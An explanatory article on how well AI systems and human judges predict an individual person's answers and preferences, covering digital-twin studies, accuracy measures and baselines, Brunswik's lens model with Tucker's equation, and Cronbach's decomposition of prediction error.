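# How accurately AI systems predict an individual person's judgments

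## What it means to predict one person's judgment

Predicting a person's judgment means stating what that person would answer, choose, like or approve, without asking them. Suppose Ruth, a 58-year-old bus driver in Ohio, once filled in a long questionnaire about her personality, money and habits. Nobody has ever asked her whether the United States should deport more people who are in the country illegally. An AI system must predict from her questionnaire whether she would support that policy.

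Ruth is fictional, but in *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the same task for 2,058 real Americans. The model received each participant's answers to about 400 questions, then answered further questions in that participant's place, a set-up called a digital twin. About 45% of the participants supported more deportations, but only 25.85% of the twins did, so at least 19 in every 100 predictions on this question were wrong. Matching percentages would have proved little about the individual predictions, because the twins in favour could still have belonged to participants who were not.

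Survey organisations want to predict individual people's judgments because finding old respondents again is expensive and many have dropped out, as *Aplaud* (2026) explains. Companies already pay for simulated consumers. CVS Health, an American pharmacy chain, used 400,000 of them to study how to get patients to take their medicine, as Dina reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). Assistants that shop or negotiate for a user depend on the same ability. Training AI on human preferences does too, because a program has to score answers the way a person would. Doctors and relatives face the same problem when a patient can no longer speak and they must judge which treatment the patient would have wanted.

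Every version of the task has a target, a predictor, cues, a question, and an answer that counts as correct. The target is the person whose judgment is being predicted, here Ruth. The predictor is the person or system making the prediction. Cues are information the predictor can use, either about Ruth (her age, her answers about money) or about the question (the policy's wording and general popularity). A cue's validity is how strongly it is associated with the correct answer, which can differ from its utilization, how strongly it is associated with the prediction.

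No record exists of what Ruth "really" thinks about deportation, so researchers use the answer she gives when asked. This is reasonable, but if she ticks a box carelessly, her answer still counts as the truth, and a predictor that got her settled view right is marked wrong.

### Who predicts, and from what

A husband, friend or grown-up child can draw on years of shared life, most of it never written down. A statistical algorithm instead works from numerical records of Ruth's ratings, purchases or questionnaire answers, and those of thousands of other people. Many such algorithms are supervised models, which learn from other people's answers to the same question. If 5,000 others have already given their view on deportation, the algorithm can identify which of their earlier answers went along with support, and then check Ruth's. A supervised model can't do this for a new policy on which nobody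 has given a view, because it has no answers to learn from.

A language model can start without those answers. It receives a text description of Ruth, called a persona, and combines it with what its training data contained about how people think. The persona may be a single line of demographics or much longer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults, about 6,500 words each. In one of its examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and a survey question is about a workplace supervisor. The interview contains no answer, but the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and so no supervisor.

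A model can predict people's choices fairly well from only a few facts about them. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website chose between pairs of policy proposals, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state companies. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) several existing language models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The best model predicted the chosen proposal 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% by chance. For each new volunteer, the models received only a profile of age, sex, education, location and political leaning, so two volunteers with the same profile got the same prediction. The accuracy therefore can't reflect differences between, for example, two 26-year-old liberal men with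 master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro. Gudiño and colleagues have in mind a software agent that each citizen trains as a personal representative, which would need to capture those differences.

User-specific reward models predict a narrower range of judgments. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, so that the language model learns to produce answers people like. An ordinary reward model learns from the pooled ratings of many people, while a user-specific one fits its scores to a single user. It typically learns from pairs of answers marked with the one the user preferred, and it almost always predicts which of two answers that user would pick.

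### How to score a prediction

To score a prediction, researchers need an answer that the predictor hasn't seen. They usually get one by holding out a question. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) does this with SHARE, a European survey of people aged fifty and over. It removes one question and its answer from a respondent's record, gives the model all the other answers, then asks the removed question. For instance, a 67-year-old has estimated her chance of reaching 80, and the model has to predict her estimate. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) instead splits the answers by date, which is closer to how people would use such a system. It builds personas from what members of a Dutch panel said before 2023 and tests them against what the same members said later.

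After a question is removed, the remaining data can still give its answer away. If a survey asks about abortion in five ways, for example, removing one question leaves four others on the same subject. Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions. Even so, participants stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews, and said enough to infer the answer to about four in ten. Ruth may have told an interviewer what she thinks about deportation even if she was never asked the deportation question.

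Accuracy can also depend on whether the question is new only to the target or new to everyone. Kim and Lee fine-tuned a language model on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that the model filled in people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

The two main measures of how well predictions match answers are average error and correlation. Average error is the average distance between prediction and answer, such as the number of points between them when people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. Correlation measures how closely predictions and answers rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they do so perfectly, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.

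| Person | Answer | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Carla | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Dev | 80 | 100 | 50 |

Predictor A puts everyone 20 points too high. Its average error is 20, but its correlation is a perfect 1 because it has the four people in the right order and the right distance apart. Predictor B says 50 for everybody. Its errors are 30, 10, 10 and 30, which also average 20, and its correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary. Someone could use A, but not B, to find that Dev is the strongest supporter, even though the two have the same average error. B's 50 is the average of the four answers, a prediction known as the item-mean baseline. A predictor's error has to be lower than this baseline's before it is evidence that the predictor can tell individuals apart.

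Correlation can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. When Park and colleagues gave their model only demographics and had it estimate five personality traits, the correlation with people's own scores was 0.73, which sounds strong. But the average error was 0.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as for giving everyone the sample's average. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a predictor that reflects this tendency gets the pattern across several traits roughly right for almost anyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) therefore argues for computing the correlation across people, one question at a time. It also helps to square the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in answers that goes along with the predictions. For a correlation of 0.3, that share is only 9%.

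Many studies turn the error into an accuracy score. Toubia and colleagues divide the gap between prediction and answer by the largest gap the scale allows, and subtract the result from one. On a five-point scale, a prediction of 2 for an answer of 4 misses by 2 out of a possible 4 and scores 50%. Their twins scored 71.72% on average, but random guessing scored 59.17%, because a random guess on a short scale often lands near the answer. The twins' lead of about 12.5 points over guessing is therefore more informative than their raw score.

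Retesting people gives an idea of how much better any predictor could do. Researchers ask the same people the same questions again after some weeks and see how well they reproduce their own answers. Toubia and colleagues' participants scored 81.72% against their earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues used these repeated answers to examine how people differed from the average answer to each question. They attributed 61.2% of that variation to stable differences and 38.8% to noise, which changes from one occasion to the next and which no predictor can be expected to foresee.

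Some studies divide a predictor's accuracy by this retest agreement. Random guessing scores 72% on this measure, so the twins' score of about 88% (71.72 / 81.72) is less close to human performance than it sounds. A predictor's accuracy can also exceed retest agreement. Suppose Ruth has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Two of her answers then agree 82% of the time (both right 81%, both wrong 1%), while a predictor that always names her settled view matches each answer 90% of the time.

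### Traits, judgments and behaviour

Research on predicting people covers their traits, their judgments and preferences, and what they do when a choice has real consequences for them. A trait score describes a person in general, such as how extraverted or anxious they are. A judgment or preference is about one particular thing, such as a policy or a song.

Errors on single answers matter least when predicting trait scores, because each score averages many answers (eight for extraversion in a common 44-statement questionnaire) and the errors tend to cancel out. In Park and colleagues' sample, the correlation between people's scores and their own scores two weeks later was 0.95. Predicting a single judgment involves no such averaging, and the judgment often does not follow from the person's traits. An extraversion score does not show, to use an example from Ahn and colleagues, that someone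 likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less.

Success in predicting one set of judgments does not always carry over to another. Ahn and colleagues found that on ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the language model captured stable, question-specific differences between people that accounted for 13.4% of all the variation around the average answers. On 29 questions about other matters, the figure was 0.4%. Yet such differences made up a similar share of the variation in both sets, 56% for the policy questions and 50% for the others. The personas may have contained more information about politics than about the other topics, or the model may have used their information poorly, and the comparison cannot show which. Ruth's deportation question is one of the easier, policy-support kind.

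Park and colleagues measured traits, attitudes and behaviour in the same people, so their study is a good test of whether accuracy on one carries over to the others. Replacing a demographic persona with interviews and survey answers raised the correlation for traits from 0.73 to 0.86, and the share of General Social Survey answers that the model got exactly right from 60.4% to 72.8%. The participants also played five economic games for real money. The richer material did not help in one of these, the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for every player gave an error of 0.28. People's own repeat choices differed by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement, but not much.

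Park and colleagues suspect that interviews bring out the values people express but miss how those values hold up when money and reputation are at stake. Five games are weak evidence for a general claim about behaviour, but they are enough to show that a model can get better at predicting what Ruth says about fairness without getting better at predicting how she splits ten dollars.

A person's past choices may be a better guide to their judgment than their stated preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two AI agents that chose on a subject's behalf, one using the subject's past choices and the other using their stated preferences. For about three-quarters of subjects, past choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as their statements did. Subjects often misjudged which agent would serve them better.

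Knowing what a person likes is not always enough to predict what they would choose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, after an interview of less than ten minutes with each and with no chance to check back. One agent bought its employee the same snowboard he already had. The purchase matched his taste closely, but he probably did not want a second one.

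## The lens model: how cues become a prediction and where accuracy is lost

The agent that bought a second snowboard had learned its employee's taste but apparently not that he already owned the same board. Other predictors have all the information they need but make the wrong prediction from it, or a different prediction each time. Psychologists use a framework called the lens model to tell these failures apart and measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

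### Brunswik's lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to explain perception. A viewer can't see the distance to a tree directly and has to infer it from cues, such as the size of the tree's image and how sharp it looks. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who compared the available information to a lens through which a person views an object. Experiments and numbers were central to Brunswik's work but of little interest to Heider.

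The lens model places cues between the fact to be judged and the judgment. When an AI system predicts Ruth's view on deportation, the fact is the answer she would give and the judgment is the system's prediction. Suppose older Americans are only slightly more likely than younger ones to favour deportations, but the system predicts support for nearly everyone over fifty. Age is then a cue with low validity (a weak relation to the real answers) and high utilization (a strong relation to the predictions). Achievement, the lens model's term for accuracy, is the correlation between predictions and real answers over many cases.

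Cues are fallible, since many 58-year-old bus drivers oppose deportations. Cues also overlap, because age, income and religiosity tend to be correlated. A predictor that lacks one cue can therefore often use another instead.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to judgments about people. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe his first application, from 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared these estimates with the patients' IQ test scores. The median clinician's estimates correlated 0.47 with the scores. The best weighted combination of the four most valid inkblot cues reached 0.48, so the median clinician did about as well as those cues allowed. When the clinicians could also read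 what the patients had said during the test, the median correlation rose to 0.64.

### Tucker's equation

Hammond and his colleagues turned the lens model into an equation, which Ledyard Tucker simplified in 1964:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Here r_a is achievement. To find the other terms, a researcher fits two weighted sums of the same cues, one to match the real answers as closely as possible and the other to match the predictions.

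R_e is the correlation between the real answers and the weighted sum of cues fitted to them. It measures how well the cues predict the answers when weighted ideally. R_s is the correlation between the predictions and the weighted sum of cues fitted to them. It equals 1 if the predictor exactly follows a weighted sum with fixed weights. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the predictor's weights have much the same effect as the ideal ones.

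C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the predictor has picked up something real that the sums miss, such as a cue the researcher never listed or two cues that matter only in combination. C is usually small, and when it is zero, achievement cannot exceed either R_e or R_s.

Suppose a predictor has R_e = 0.70, R_s = 0.90, G = 0.60 and C = 0.05. The first part of the equation is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.378, and the second adds about 0.016, so r_a is about 0.39. The table shows how r_a changes when one term improves and the others stay the same.

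| What improves | G | R_e | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Consistency | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Cues | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Weights | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Better weights would improve this predictor the most. Raising G to 0.95 would increase the share of variation that the predictions account for from about 15% to 38%, without any new information about the target. Making the predictor perfectly consistent would barely help.

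For a language model, a low R_e means that the persona lacks the information the answer depends on. If Ruth's questionnaire covers nothing related to immigration, a more capable model will hardly do better unless it finds patterns that a weighted sum misses. Otherwise, better prediction requires asking Ruth more questions, or different ones.

A low G means that the cues contain useful information but the model weights them wrongly. Language models learn which attributes go with which opinions from text, and what people write about bus drivers may not match how bus drivers answer surveys. One common error is giving too much weight to group membership. A supervised model avoids much of this problem because it learns its weights from real answers to the question.

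A low R_s can have two causes. One is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same persona can give different answers on different runs. Averaging several runs removes most of this noise. The other is that the predictor follows a stable rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as considering age only for people who have retired, and averaging doesn't fix that. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that human judges tend to become less consistent as the number of cues grows, and that language models are often more consistent than people when labeling data.

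Breaking accuracy into its components can change what a study appears to show. One researcher compared clinicians with different amounts of training, who predicted 30 patients' IQs from ten inkblot cues, and concluded that experience didn't improve performance. Hammond and his colleagues applied the lens model equation to the same data. The groups were equally consistent, but the clinicians with more training had a higher G, so they knew more about which cues to trust.

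Tucker's equation explains correlation only, so a predictor that is too high, too low or too extreme for everybody needs a separate check.

### How well people do, and a problem with measuring it

The largest review of lens-model research is by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 task environments from 86 papers, and Dhami and Mumpower give its average achievement as 0.56. The working paper of the year before used a slightly different collection, 259 environments from 78 papers, and reports these averages:

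| Term | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 (median 0.91) |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.79 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 |
| Leftovers, C | 0.05 |

On these figures, people know quite well which cues matter, and they lose about as much accuracy to weak cues and to their own inconsistency as to wrong weights. But matching gets worse with more cues: G averaged 0.88 in environments with two or three cues and 0.71 in those with more. A persona built from 400 questionnaire answers has far more cues than a typical lens-model task.

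The averages probably overstate how accurately one person's opinions can be predicted, because many of the tasks were laboratory exercises. Karelaia and Hogarth also excluded research on interpersonal conflict where the task was to predict another person's judgment. A smaller review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found an average achievement of 0.42 across 43 tasks, but only 0.22 for studies in psychology.

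Researchers usually estimate G by fitting a separate weighted sum to each participant's judgments and comparing it with the ideal weights. Leipold and colleagues, in *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, argue that this can badly bias G, and therefore conclusions about how well people judge. With a few dozen judgments per person, much of the variation in the estimated weights is due to chance. If the researcher has also omitted a cue, or assumed a straight-line relation where the real one is curved, part of that error ends up in the weights.

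Their remedy is a hierarchical model, which fits everyone's judgments at once. It gives each person individual weights but treats these as variations on a common pattern, so it can use other people's judgments to help estimate the weights of someone whose own judgments are few or erratic. In simulations, this gave much more accurate estimates of G, especially when the researcher had left out cues or combinations of cues. Leipold and colleagues also found that the choice of method mattered in real data on how healthy foods seem to people and how well people judge their own memory. The average G of 0.81 comes from the older method, so it may need revising.

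Borrowing information from other people's judgments can hide how one person differs from the rest. If Ruth has unusual priorities and has made only a few judgments, a hierarchical model will underestimate how much her priorities differ from other people's.

### When the thing to predict is a judgment

Brunswik's viewer estimates a distance, and Hammond's clinicians estimated an IQ score. A system that predicts Ruth's answer about deportation is estimating something that is itself a judgment. Ruth bases that judgment on her own cues, such as the wording of the question and what she knows about the policy. The prediction therefore involves two lenses, one with the predictor as the judge and one with Ruth as the judge.

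A researcher can predict Ruth's judgments in two ways. One is to build a digital twin from facts about her, which researchers check by comparing many people on the same question. The other, which psychologists call policy capturing, is to start from features of the thing she is judging and compare many of her own judgments.

Imagine that Ruth reads descriptions of 40 people who are in the country illegally and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly she feels that each should be allowed to stay. The descriptions vary in how long the person has lived in the United States, whether they have children there and whether they have a criminal record. A researcher regresses her ratings on these features, which means finding the weights that bring a sum of the features closest to the ratings. The result might be:

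rating = 30 + 2 × years in the country + 20 if there are children − 40 if there is a criminal record

A parent with ten years in the country and no criminal record gets 70, and the same parent with a criminal record gets 30. For Ruth, having children counts as much as ten years of residence. The formula doesn't require her age, job or personality, and it applies to people she has never read about.

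The method can predict a person's judgments very well. Hammond fitted a formula to each clinician's IQ estimates for 39 patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for another 39. The median correlation was 0.85. The four best inkblot cues predicted the patients' measured IQ with a correlation of only 0.48, so a clinician's estimate of a patient's IQ was much easier to predict than the patient's actual score.

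Dhami and Mumpower report that later studies of many kinds of judge have mostly found that such formulas fit well, and that the average formula needs only about three cues. A good fit doesn't prove that people add up weighted cues in their heads, because simpler rules, including some that rely on a single cue, also reproduce many people's judgments. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the same technique to compare organisations with language models, checking whether both weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree.

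People are worse at reporting their weights than at applying them. Hammond's clinicians couldn't accurately say how much each cue had counted, which fits the later finding that people's past choices often reveal at least as much as their stated preferences do. Participants in other studies did better when researchers showed them several sets of weights and asked them to pick their own.

Policy capturing needs many past judgments on similar cases. A formula with nine cues has ten numbers to estimate, nine weights and a constant, so with ten cases it can usually fit any ratings perfectly, even random ones. In a study of bail decisions, 81 British judges each decided 41 hypothetical cases that differed on nine cues. Seven of the cases were repeats, used to measure each judge's consistency, and the researchers held back another seven to test the formula. Participants in the studies Karelaia and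 Hogarth collected made 88 judgments each on average. Most people have never made 88 comparable judgments about deportation, and any they have made are not written down. Ratings of songs, films or chatbot answers are easier to collect in such numbers.

The cases also need enough variety. If nearly everyone in Ruth's 40 descriptions who has lived in the country for a long time also has children, a formula based only on whether someone has children will predict her judgments almost as well as one based only on years in the country. But the two formulas will give different predictions for a childless man who arrived 25 years ago. Dhami and Mumpower describe the same effect between two people, who can agree on many cases for different reasons because the cues overlap. A predictor that has performed well on familiar cases may therefore still weight the cues differently from Ruth.

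### Models that beat the judges they copy

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that a linear model of a judge, fitted only to that judge's own decisions, can be more accurate than the judge, even though the model is never given the correct answers. This is possible because judges have off days, get distracted and treat identical cases differently, while the model gives each cue the judge's usual weight in every case.

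In Tucker's terms, replacing a judge with the formula sets R_s to 1, and achievement becomes G × R_e. That product averaged 0.64 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The formula discards anything useful in C, so it is less accurate than a judge who has insight that a weighted sum can't express.

Goldberg's result applies to whoever is making the prediction. If Ruth's brother predicts her answers, a formula fitted to his predictions may well do better than he does. It doesn't apply in the same way to Ruth, whose own answers count as correct even when she departs from her principles. Her R_s limits how accurate any predictor can be, as R_e does in an ordinary prediction. When Hammond and his colleagues had pairs of people learn to predict each other's judgments, participants learned more about more reliable partners.

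### Funder's four stages

Tucker's equation measures lost accuracy after the judgments have been made. The psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model describes the steps that lead to an accurate judgment of a person. According to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), a cue must be relevant, available, detected and properly used, in that order. A failure at any stage is enough to make the judgment inaccurate.

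Suppose Ruth once spent her day off driving a colleague to an immigration hearing, and a friend and a language model each predict her view on deportation.

The drive has to be relevant, meaning that people who do such things tend to oppose deportations. It probably is, but Ruth may help a colleague and still favour a strict policy. Relevance depends on Ruth and people like her, so it is the same for the friend and the model.

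The cue also has to be available. The friend may have been in the car or heard about it afterwards. The model has this information only if the persona includes it. A questionnaire about personality, money and habits would not cover it, but a two-hour interview might if the subject came up.

An available cue may still go unnoticed. The friend may have been thinking about something else when Ruth told the story. The model receives every word of an interview transcript, but one sentence among 6,500 words may have little effect on its processing.

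Finally, the predictor has to draw the right conclusion. The friend may attribute the drive to Ruth's habit of never saying no. The model may register the story but still base its prediction on her age and home state.

With a human judge, researchers can only infer from the answers whether a cue was missed or misused, but with a language model they can also examine its internal activity. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for a judgment about texts rather than people, whether a human or an AI had written a German passage. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six open models and their further-trained versions. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The models had therefore detected the cues but used them wrongly.

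Training on correct examples didn't reliably fix this. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but ended up reversed for chat messages. If the same happens with judgments about people, training a model on one kind of question could make it worse at another, even though it still has all the information it needs.

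### Language models as judges of people

Several recent studies have treated a language model as the judge in the lens model, or have measured the same quantities under other names. Härtel gave 406 LinkedIn profiles to Microsoft Copilot, then running on the older model GPT-4, and had it rate each person's personality and intelligence twice. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was as high as 0.81 for easily observed traits and as low as 0.31 for less visible ones. Copilot's ratings correlated best with people's test scores for intelligence (0.24), openness (0.20) and extraversion (0.20). Härtel also coded 32 cues in the profiles and found that Copilot used some valid ones but overgeneralised from them and rated people too favourably.

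Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the lost accuracy. Marengo and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, combined inferences from several points in time, which should remove much of the noise. Different language models then agreed with one another at 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the trait. Even after the researchers also averaged across models, correlations with people's descriptions of themselves were only 0.18 to 0.31. The models appear to draw similar conclusions about personality from social media posts, but much of what they infer doesn't match how people describe themselves. Checking one model's prediction against another's adds little when both use the same cues in the same way.

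Language models also seem to treat people as more predictable than they are. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 fairly small models the answers of 272 people on one psychological scale and had them predict the answers on six others. The models reproduced the pattern of which traits go together, but made the links stronger than they are in people, even after allowing for measurement error. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the personality answers of 816 people and nine further scales, and also found that models reproduce the human pattern closely. A model can get that pattern right and still be wrong about many individuals. If anxious people tend to sleep badly, a model that predicts bad sleep for every anxious person reproduces the link but is wrong about those who sleep well.

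The fullest lens-model study so far is by Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries and described each to two language models by 31 facts: country, nine details of the person's circumstances and 21 statements about values. The models answered 15 attitude questions in each person's place. Suchecki and Florès then fitted weighted sums of the 31 facts both to the people's answers and to the models'. Their averages imply roughly these values for Tucker's equation:

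| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, R_e | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Matching, G | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Achievement, r_a | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Weak cues cause the largest loss of accuracy. Even with ideal weights applied perfectly consistently, the correlation would reach only about 0.44. Noise in the respondents' own answers accounts for part of this shortfall.

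Wrong weights are the next source of lost accuracy. With ideal weights and no other change, Gemini's correlation would rise from 0.28 to nearly 0.4. Goldberg's method, which replaces Gemini with a formula fitted to its own answers, would raise it only to about 0.31. Gemini ran on a setting that almost eliminates randomness, so its R_s of 0.83 is below 1 mostly because its rule isn't a simple weighted sum. For GPT-5-mini, differences between repeated runs account for about two-thirds of the variation that a formula fitted to its answers leaves unexplained.

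The models made errors by giving too much weight to cues that sound like the question. One question asked how far people feel personally responsible for reducing climate change. The best single predictor of respondents' answers was the country they lived in. How much they cared about nature accounted for 25% of the predictable differences in their answers, but 54% in Gemini's answers and 62% in GPT-5-mini's. The models also inferred too readily that people who value equality want the government to reduce differences in income.

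Suchecki and Florès also tested GPT-5-mini with cues removed. When they withheld the most influential fact for each question, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. When they withheld the top three, the share of personas that gave the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. A person who knew less about the respondents might have shown more doubt, but GPT-5-mini could not indicate any because the prompt allowed only one of the listed answers.

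## Telling knowledge of one person apart from knowledge of people in general

GPT-5-mini's answers became more alike when Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential facts about each respondent. A predictor that gives everyone nearly the same answer can look accurate if that answer is close to the average.

Suppose five people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and answer 80, 90, 70, 85 and 75. One predictor gives 80 for everyone. Its errors are 0, 10, 10, 5 and 5 points, an average of 6, so its normalized accuracy (100 minus the average error) is 94. A second predictor gives 60, 70, 50, 65 and 55. It is 20 points too low every time, so it scores only 80, but it gets every difference between the five people right. Adding 20 points to each of its predictions would make them all correct, whereas adding the same number to each of the first predictor's answers would still leave them identical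 for all five people.

### The item-mean baseline

The method that predicts 80 for everybody is an item-mean baseline. To keep each person's own answer out of the average used to predict it, Ahn and colleagues divided participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the average of the other four. In all four datasets they examined, this baseline was more accurate than a language model given a description of each person, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. They used older language models (GPT-3, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of GPT-4.1 and a fine-tuned open model).

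Studies rarely compare a model's predictions with an item-mean baseline, which predicts that everyone will give the average answer to each question. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human respondents. Only six of the studies that favoured this use compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six included the baseline.

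One objection to the baseline is that it requires other people's answers to the same question, which a company testing a new product doesn't have. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* leaves out majority-answer baselines for this reason. The objection is reasonable if the only alternative to a language model is no prediction at all. But a high score still wouldn't show that the model knows about individuals, because it can also learn roughly what most people think from its training data. If the model scores below the baseline, that general knowledge could account for its whole score.

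The median can be a harder single answer to beat than the mean. If nine people answer 100 and one answers 0, predicting the mean of 90 for everyone scores 82, but predicting the median of 100 scores 90. The median always gives the smallest average error of any single answer, and the most common answer gives the most exact matches.

### Cronbach's four components

Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s. They measured "empathy" by having one person fill in a questionnaire as they thought another person would, then adding up the errors. Cronbach's technical report *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954) showed that such a score mixes four different things.

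Any answer can be written as a sum of four parts:

answer = overall average + person's tendency + question's tendency + remainder

The person's tendency is how far that person's average answer lies above or below everyone's. The question's tendency is the same for the question, and the remainder is whatever is left. Predictions split up in the same way. Cronbach compared each part of the predictions with the matching part of the answers and squared the gaps. The average squared error is then exactly the sum of four components:

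average squared error = elevation + differential elevation + stereotype accuracy + differential accuracy

Suppose Ruth rates a sugar tax 20 and a higher minimum wage 80, while her brother rates them 60 and 80. A predictor estimates that both will rate the tax 50 and the minimum wage increase 90.

| Component | Part compared | Answers | Predictions | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Overall average | 60 | 70 | 100 |
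| Differential elevation | Person's tendency | Ruth −10, brother +10 | 0 for both | 100 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Question's tendency | Tax −20, wage +20 | Tax −20, wage +20 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | Remainder | −10 or +10 | 0 throughout | 100 |

The gaps add up to 300, which is also the average of the squares of the four errors (30, 10, −10 and 10). Every component is an amount of error, despite two of the names, so smaller is better. This predictor is exactly right about how much more popular the wage is than the tax, but it contains no information about how Ruth and her brother differ. Lowering all its predictions by 10 would remove the elevation error and turn it into the item-mean baseline. Reducing the remaining 200 requires knowledge of the two people.

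Knowledge of one person can be of two kinds. Differential elevation concerns who gives higher answers in general. In some questionnaires, higher answers reflect only a habit of ticking high numbers, and Cronbach advised ignoring differential elevation there. But if every question measures morale, higher answers show who has the highest morale. Differential accuracy concerns a person's particular pattern of answers, such as Ruth's unusual dislike of the sugar tax.

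Cronbach used the components to question several findings of his day. Chowdhry and Newcomb had reported that group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of their group would agree with various statements. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders might have used the right part of the percentage scale more often, without being any better at telling which statements were popular. Dymond had found that people who judged others accurately were also easy to judge. Cronbach argued that this could happen even between people who had never met, because someone who uses a scale as most people do will make smaller errors when judging others, and others will make smaller errors when judging them.

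A judge can quickly gain knowledge of people in general. In a study by Lorge and Diamond that Cronbach discusses, judges estimated what proportion of people would answer each question on an ability test correctly. The worst judges' estimates correlated 0.56 with the real proportions, and the best judges' estimates correlated 0.73. After the researchers told the judges how hard a few of the questions were, these correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.77.

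Cronbach tried his method on eight applicants for interviewing jobs at Cornell University. Each applicant interviewed the other seven and then predicted how they would answer questions about the interview, such as how much at ease they had felt. The applicants' predictions of which questions would get higher answers correlated 0.74 with the truth on average, but their correlations for differences between people were mostly low. Differential accuracy still looked like a stable skill, because the same applicants did well on one question after another (a reliability of 0.73). However, their success at ranking other people was barely consistent (0.18), while how widely they spread their predictions was much more so (0.79). Cronbach says himself that eight people are too few to settle anything, but the case shows how a habit of spreading predictions more or less widely can look like insight into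 individuals.

### Why real knowledge can lose to the average

The spread of predictions matters because of how it enters the error. For one question, once the averages match:

error = s_p² + s_a² − 2·r·s_p·s_a

Here s_a is the standard deviation of the answers (a measure of how widely they spread), s_p is the standard deviation of the predictions, and r is the correlation between answers and predictions. The error is smallest when s_p equals r times s_a. A predictor whose predictions correlate weakly with the answers should therefore predict smaller differences between people than there are.

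If answers to an item have a standard deviation of 20, predicting the average for everyone (the item-mean baseline) gives a mean squared error of 400. Predictions that correlate 0.4 with the answers do worse than the baseline, with an error of 480, if they are spread as widely as the answers. If their standard deviation is cut to 8, they do better, with an error of 336, although they carry the same information about individuals. Predictions with a correlation of r beat the baseline only if their standard deviation is less than 2r times that of the answers.

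Cronbach concluded that teachers should give pupils different arithmetic work if they can judge each pupil's arithmetic well, but would do better to teach art to all pupils in much the same way if they can only guess at each one's creative potential. He also cited Gage's finding that people predict a stranger's answers better when they describe a typical member of the stranger's group than when they try to describe the individual.

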